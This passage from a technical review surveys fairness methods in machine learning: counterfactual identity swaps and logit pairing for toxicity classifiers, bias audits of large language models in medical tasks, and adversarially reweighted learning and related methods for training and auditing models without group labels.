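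In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) tried to filter out asymmetric pairs. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate each sentence's probability, and applied the penalty only when the swapped sentence was at least as probable as the original. For example, in a hateful sentence telling Mexicans to go back to their countries, "Mexicans" can plausibly be replaced with "Hispanics" but not with "women".

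On posts from the social network Gab, the filtered version had an F1 score of 73.3, the same as an ordinary classifier, while the nontoxic-only rule scored 70.0. F1 combines the share of hate speech that a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct. On posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the scores were 82.0 with the filter, 77.6 with the nontoxic-only rule and 78.5 for the ordinary classifier. But the filter is rough. When annotators chose which of two swaps better preserved a sentence, their choice matched GPT-2's only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also counted a smaller CTF gap as an improvement on stereotyped sentences, so their results do not show that the classifier kept the differences that matter.

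### Better swaps, live audits and a public release

Single-word swaps can also produce nonsense. In *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, Lohia (2022) gives the example of a statue of Christ in a church becoming a statue of Vishnu in a church. His method changes related words together, so that "She is going to church" also yields "He is going to temple", and then retrains the classifier on the copies whose predicted label changed. A questionable extension also replaces words that influence the prediction with their opposites, turning "a polite white man" into "a rude black woman", but keeps the original label. In a toxicity classifier, that could teach the model to ignore rudeness.

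In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), including Beutel, used a language model, Google's LaMDA, to rewrite comments instead. They asked it to remove all references to Islam from 200 harmless comments. Three of the researchers then judged whether each rewrite was fluent, kept the meaning and toxicity label, and no longer mentioned Islam. LaMDA succeeded in 62.3% of its rewrites, compared with 84.5% for a word list that replaced Islamic terms with Christian ones. The two methods did about equally well on comments about Judaism, sexual orientation and transgender people.

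When the team ran the successful rewrites through Perspective, Google's public toxicity classifier, LaMDA's versions lowered scores by an average of 0.15 and the word list's Christian substitutes by 0.08. The averages are not strictly comparable, because each method succeeded on different comments. But Fryer and colleagues suspected that the classifier treated all mentions of religion as somewhat toxic, which swapping one religion for another cannot reveal. CTF cannot reveal it either, because it compares identity terms only with each other.

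Word lists and rewrites both test a classifier on examples chosen in advance. Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, proposed checking every prediction after a classifier goes into use. They train a second model, A, to predict a person's group, and calculate

PS(x) = |∇A(x)| · |∇F(x)|

where F is the classifier and the gradients show how strongly each input feature affects each model's output. The result is large when the features that reveal someone's group also drive the decision, and the system can then pass the case to a person. It needs group labels for training but not in use. It can raise false alarms, because a feature may correlate with group membership and still be a legitimate reason for a decision. It also requires access to both models' internals, which rules out audits by journalists and other outsiders.

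Google released CLP publicly on April 6, 2023, by adding it to TensorFlow Model Remediation, which already contained MinDiff. Radharapu (2023) announced the release in *Counterfactual Logit Pairing*. TensorFlow's documentation, *Counterfactual Logit Pairing for Model Remediation*, recommends CLP for cases where a prediction changes with the identity term but should not, though developers still have to decide which cases those are.

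### Identity swaps in large language models

Researchers now use the same kind of swap to test large language models, but these models often change their answers after any edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions about patients. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, and rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

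The comparison can also reveal real bias. When the researchers asked another model, Qwen3-32B, whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse, changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The shift was consistent but rarely large enough to change the answer. Garg and colleagues had no neutral edit to compare with, so part of their baseline gap of 0.140 may reflect sensitivity to any word change, though such sensitivity would not easily explain a drop from 0.98 to 0.02.

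Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used this kind of check in a large audit of 17 models in 24 configurations. Each configuration assessed patients in pain and decided whether to give them opioids. The patients covered every combination of four races and two sexes, which the prompt either stated or implied through a name. They compared each patient with a white man with the same medical case, and also measured how often a model changed its answer when the prompt stayed the same.

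None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In the 50 cases written by clinicians, all but one of the 238 differences in rated pain were reliably smaller than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The choice of model mattered far more. Depending on the model, the white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

The null result is strong for pain ratings but weaker for treatment. In the first part of the study, which used four models and six cases, the researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. The commercial models were also small, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In an earlier audit of emergency triage by the same researchers, gender swaps changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions in five commercial models, so the result for pain may not extend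 to other medical tasks.

These tests mostly ask for a rating or a choice, but people usually ask language models for free text. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) adapted paired penalties to free text. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and had a language model sort them under a policy written with experts. The answer should stay the same in 1,737 pairs and differ in 379, and either is acceptable in the other 466. This sorting deals with asymmetric cases before training, which the nontoxic-only rule had failed to do.

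They then trained a small model by reinforcement learning, using a second model, the reward model, to score its answers. The reward model was biased. It gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a black person in 69.0% of comparisons, and when it mentioned a man instead of a woman in 73.8%.

The remedy closest to CLP penalized differences in the probabilities of the next word under the two prompts. It did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse in free text, where small differences accumulated. The model described the job when asked about the role of a male change management executive, but wrote largely about gender inclusion when asked about a female one. The language models that judged the results gave the best ratings to a method that swapped the identity words and then compared the rewards of both sets of answers under the same prompt.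 All the methods slowed the growth of bias during training, but none prevented it.

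## Reweighting training examples when groups are unknown

Gradient reversal needs group labels for at least a few hundred people, and counterfactual logit pairing needs a list of identity terms. Lahoti and colleagues designed adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) to work without either. An adversary finds the kinds of examples on which a classifier makes many errors and gives them more weight in training. The researchers expected these examples to include many members of the worst-served groups.

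### Why the goal needs group labels

Their goal was max-min fairness, or the best possible results for the worst-served group. A network cannot train on AUC directly, because AUC does not change smoothly as the network's weights change. The researchers therefore used L_s(h), the average loss of a model h on group s:

min over h in H of ( max over s in S of L_s(h) )

Training can alternate between putting more weight on the group with the highest loss and adjusting the model to reduce the weighted loss. This method requires group labels, because without them developers cannot compute each group's loss to find which is highest.

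In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues proposed handling unknown groups with distributionally robust optimization (DRO). As Lahoti and colleagues describe it, developers choose a minimum group size α, such as 10% of the data, and training reduces the highest average loss among all sets of examples larger than that. A model that does well on every such set also does well on every social group above that size.

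The weakness of DRO is that the worst set may not be a social group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 loan applicants belong to a badly served group, and 100 others have the wrong outcome recorded because of random clerical errors. An accurate model's predictions will differ from the faulty records, so those 100 applicants will have some of the highest losses. With α at 10%, training may concentrate on them and push the model to reproduce the errors.

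ARL is limited to groups that a simple function can pick out. Given a family F of functions that output 0 or 1, a set of examples is computationally identifiable if some function in F outputs 1 for exactly those examples. The function can use a person's features x and true label y, but not the sensitive attribute. In the paper's illustration, a classifier makes most of its errors on positive examples near the bottom of a plot. The simple rule "low on the plot and positive" picks out many members of the badly served group without using group membership. Random clerical errors are scattered across the plot, so no simple rule picks them out.

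### How the adversary sets the weights

The classifier h and the adversary f train in turn on the objective

min over h, max over f of Σ λ(x_i, y_i) · ℓ(h(x_i), y_i)

where ℓ is the loss on one example and λ is its weight. The adversary gives each example a score between 0 and 1, and a formula converts the scores into weights:

λ_i = 1 + n · f_i / Σ f_j

Here n is the number of examples. Suppose four examples have scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, which add up to 1.2. The first three each get a weight of 1 + 4 × 0.1 / 1.2 = 1.33, and the fourth gets 1 + 4 × 0.9 / 1.2 = 4. Dividing by the sum stops the adversary from increasing the loss without limit by raising every weight. Adding 1 keeps every example in training.

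The weights always add up to 2n, and half of that total is spread evenly across the examples. The classifier therefore minimizes an equal mix of the ordinary average loss and an average weighted toward the adversary's chosen examples. This compromise between average and worst-case performance may help explain why ARL rarely reduced overall AUC.

The classifier had two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 units, but a linear adversary worked best. A linear adversary multiplies each feature and the label by learned numbers, adds the results, and converts the total to a score. It can give more weight to broad regions of the data, but it cannot single out scattered individuals. A more flexible adversary could memorize outliers, which would give ARL the same weakness as DRO. However, a linear adversary misses some patterns. For example, it cannot give more weight to positive examples in one group and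 negative examples in another, because a positive label moves the total in the same direction for everyone.

On the Adult census data, the weights clustered near 1 and 4. Given these clusters, the formula implies that the adversary gave the higher weight to about a third of the examples. These included the classifier's mistakes and all the high earners, even those it had classified correctly. High earners make up only 23% of the data, so ARL was partly correcting an imbalance between the two labels.

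### Results on the three datasets

The researchers removed race and sex from the data and used them only to measure the results. They tuned every method for overall AUC, except one version of DRO, which they tuned using its inventors' procedure. They averaged the results over 10 runs. They also compared ARL with two kinds of method that need group labels. Inverse probability weighting gives more weight to members of small groups, or to rare combinations of group and label. Min-Diff penalizes differences between groups' scores.

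| Method | Needs group labels | Worst-group AUC: Adult / LSAC / COMPAS | Smallest-group AUC: Adult / LSAC / COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | 0.867 / 0.790 / 0.674 | 0.875 / 0.824 / 0.774 |
| DRO, original tuning | No | 0.843 / 0.638 / 0.572 | 0.891 / 0.677 / 0.593 |
| DRO, tuned for AUC | No | 0.869 / 0.683 / 0.616 | 0.933 / 0.729 / 0.704 |
| Weighting by group | Yes | 0.876 / 0.772 / 0.679 | 0.883 / 0.775 / 0.759 |
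| Weighting by group and label | Yes | 0.877 / 0.784 / 0.678 | 0.932 / 0.785 / 0.764 |
| Min-Diff | Yes | 0.835 / 0.805 / 0.645 | 0.863 / 0.840 / 0.748 |
| ARL | No | 0.881 / 0.798 / 0.658 | 0.942 / 0.832 / 0.785 |

The paper's abstract reports notable improvements for the worst-served groups "in multiple datasets". Compared with the baseline, ARL gained 1.4 points on Adult and 0.8 on LSAC, the law school data, but lost 1.6 on COMPAS, the data on repeat arrests. The researchers described the COMPAS result as no notable difference, although the loss is larger than either gain. ARL outperformed DRO on all the datasets, but Min-Diff did better than ARL on LSAC, and both weighting methods did better for the worst-served group on COMPAS. The researchers' claim that ARL outperformed state-of-the-art alternatives on all the datasets is therefore too broad. Still, ARL often matched or beat methods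 that had information it lacked.

The largest gain was for Black women, the smallest group in Adult, whose AUC rose from 0.875 to 0.942. The worst-group AUC rose much less because white men, whose average barely changed from 0.879 to 0.881, became the lowest-scoring group under ARL. The baseline's worst-group AUC of 0.867 is lower than any single group's average, probably because its results for Black women varied widely between runs.

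The comparison with DRO is less informative than it looks. When α is 100%, the only set DRO protects is the whole dataset, which makes it the same as ordinary training. A well-tuned version should therefore come close to the baseline, but the version tuned for AUC had an overall AUC of 0.709 on LSAC, compared with 0.813 for the baseline. This suggests that the range of settings tried or the implementation put DRO at a disadvantage.

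Much of the gain on Adult may also come from rebalancing the labels. Weighting examples by group alone produced an AUC of 0.883 for Black women, while weighting by group and label produced 0.932. Similarly, ARL's AUC for Black women was 0.879 when the adversary received only race and sex, and 0.907 when it also received the label. The researchers did not report results for weighting by label alone, which would have shown how much the search for groups contributed.

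### Whether simple functions can find the groups

Lahoti and colleagues explained the poor result on COMPAS by arguing that its groups are harder to identify. They trained a linear model to guess each person's race and sex from the other features and the label, and reported its accuracy. Always guessing the larger group can also score well, so the table adds the accuracy of that approach for Adult and COMPAS, calculated from the public data files. The race figures count only white and Black people, the groups the paper lists.

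| Attribute | Linear model's accuracy | Always guessing the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Race, Adult | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sex, Adult | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Race, COMPAS | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Sex, COMPAS | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Only the result for sex in Adult is clearly better than always guessing the largest group. On LSAC, the accuracy was 0.94 for race and 0.58 for sex. Most of the students are white, so 0.94 may be little better than a constant guess. The larger of two groups makes up at least half of the students, so 0.58 is at most 8 points better.

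These accuracies therefore neither support nor disprove the claim that race is identifiable in Adult but not in COMPAS. A model can rank people usefully by their probability of being Black even if it never puts that probability above one half. Moreover, ARL needs to find only the group members for whom the classifier does badly.

Another of the paper's experiments suggests that hidden groups are only part of the problem on COMPAS. Giving the adversary race, sex and the label prevented the loss seen when groups were unknown, but worst-group AUC was 0.681, only 0.7 points above the baseline.

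The COMPAS result also troubled the reviewers at NeurIPS, which published the paper by Lahoti and colleagues. One of the three reviewers called it concerning that race was not identifiable in criminal justice data, where prior records and arrests are known to be racially biased. The same reviewer asked when the method might miss important groups and wanted theoretical guarantees. Another suspected that a more complex adversary would just find outliers. The meta-review recommended acceptance but called a clear explanation of the COMPAS result critically important. Lahoti and colleagues replied that the demographic signals in the data are too weak to predict groups well and that their 0.61 accuracy in predicting race agreed with earlier work, which restates the finding without explaining it.

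Their other explanation, errors in the COMPAS labels, is more plausible. To test how such errors affect training, they flipped randomly chosen labels in Adult and measured AUC for women. With α at 20%, DRO's AUC was about the same as ARL's until more than 20% of the labels were wrong, and then fell sharply. ARL's AUC also fell as errors increased, but less steeply.

Random label errors are easier for ARL to handle because its adversary, a simple function, cannot find them. Uneven policing causes errors in a pattern that the adversary can learn, so ARL could put extra weight on the mislabeled examples and train the classifier to reproduce the bias in policing.

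TomFrederik, in *Reproducibility Project*, rebuilt ARL in the software framework PyTorch, aiming to reproduce the paper's results and extend the method to images of handwritten characters. The repository includes code for rerunning the experiments and the search for the best settings, along with the original results for comparison.

### Later methods without group labels

Several later methods try to distinguish a badly served group from noise more reliably. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) surveyed them in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*. In a 2023 paper, Deepayan Chakrabarti argued that ARL may fail to track groups because the pattern of unfairness changes during training. His method, Sure, divides the classifier's internal representations into bins and looks for a region where the error rate is too high to be explained by chance. It then gives more weight to every example in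 that region, including those the classifier gets right. If it finds no such region, training continues with equal weights.

Knowledge distillation does not involve searching for a group. Developers train a "teacher" model until it fits the training data very closely, then train a "student" on the teacher's probabilities instead of the original yes-or-no labels. According to Wang and colleagues, this gives more weight to hard examples that the teacher classifies correctly.

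Blind Pareto Fairness addresses a different weakness of max-min fairness, which considers only the worst-served group. Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time for that group, but one is right 95% of the time for everyone else and the other only 85%. The two models are equally good under max-min fairness. Blind Pareto Fairness protects every sufficiently large group but rules out the 85% model, because that model makes some people worse off without helping anyone.

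Wang and colleagues concluded that methods focused on worst-case performance cannot guarantee fairness for specific demographic groups. They also noted that researchers usually simulate missing labels by deleting a column from a complete dataset, as Lahoti and colleagues did. People who withhold their race or sex may differ from those who disclose it, so a method could do worse in practice than in these tests.

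However, the survey's own definition of Rawlsian fairness is questionable. Under this definition, the fairest model is the one with the least variance in utility between groups, so unlike max-min fairness, it can rank a more equal model above one that serves the worst-off group better.

Some recent work uses sensitive attributes to find groups but limits their role in predictions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*, trained several small networks, called experts, to predict a numerical outcome from nonsensitive features. A separate gating network uses the sensitive attributes to decide how much each expert contributes, so the groups it forms can combine race, sex and age in ways nobody specified in advance. The training loss is

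L = (1 − α) · L_average + α · L_worst

where L_worst is the loss of the worst-served group the model has found, and α here is the weight on that loss. Liu and colleagues found that values between 0.05 and 0.1 worked well. Their method improved results for the worst-served groups in simulations and on three real datasets while keeping overall accuracy competitive.

This method would not help a credit card issuer that is not allowed to ask about race. The gating network needs the sensitive attributes for every new prediction because it uses them to set each expert's share of the result, even though no expert receives them. The method is better suited to a hospital that already records patients' race and sex.

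### Evaluating a model without group labels

Lahoti and colleagues could show that ARL helped Black women in Adult only because the dataset records race and sex. A company with no such records could train a model with ARL but could not tell whether it had worked. The researchers acknowledged this limitation and, in reply to the reviewers, suggested that a team with group labels for a small validation set could check whether the highly weighted examples include the groups it cares about.

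A small labeled set can also measure gaps directly, but not very precisely. With 400 people from each of two groups and approval rates near 50%, the margin of error for the difference in rates is about 7 percentage points, so a test of that size would reveal a severe problem but could easily miss a modest improvement.

The available methods depend on what the team knows. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (2024) separates cases with limited or noisy group information from cases with none. In a noisy case, a team might guess people's groups from their names or addresses. Suppose two groups are equally large and the guess is wrong with probability e, whatever the model predicted. Each guessed group then contains some members of the other, so the measured gap is too small:

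measured gap = (1 − 2e) · true gap

If 20% of the guesses about group membership are wrong, a real gap of 10 points appears as 6. A team that knows the error rate can correct for this. But if the guesses are wrong more often for people the model rejects, the measured gap can be too large or too small, and this correction no longer works.

A team without group information can still measure inequality between individuals. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, is 0 when everyone has the same amount and rises as a few people hold more of the total. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024) compared such measures with gaps between demographic groups, using tweets from 174,000 users during 2021. Reducing inequality between individuals can also narrow the gaps between groups, but the researchers cautioned that it does not always do so.

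Suppose four users receive 2, 2, 8 and 8 replies. If each of two groups has one user with 2 replies and one with 8, the group averages are equal. If one group has both users with 2 replies and the other has both with 8, the averages differ by 6. The Gini coefficient is the same in both cases because it depends only on the four numbers.

Even a team with some group labels can misread an audit. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that compared five training methods on US census data and recommended one. Hiding some or all of the group labels from the training methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it more often, in 53.8% of comparisons. The new seed also changed which data the audit sampled, so the second figure measures the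 instability of the whole procedure, not just the training algorithms.

Tomar kept the true labels for evaluating the models and choosing between them, so we can infer little from the result about an auditor who has no labels to test with. It shows that missing training labels may matter less than the audit's ordinary variation between runs, which a single run would not reveal.

In the same audits, one method set separate decision thresholds for each group to bring them closer to equalized odds. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points, both for the population as a whole and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. Reporting only the smaller gap between men and women could have made this look like an improvement.

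Which group was worst served also varied from run to run. When this method reduced a gap by race or sex but made results worse for some combination of the two, the worst-served combination differed from the ordinary model's 73.4% of the time. But it also differed between two runs of the ordinary model 58.4% of the time. Tomar recommends that audits publish such baselines next to their results. An audit of a method like ARL, which aims to help the worst-served group, should also name that group and report how often it changes between runs.
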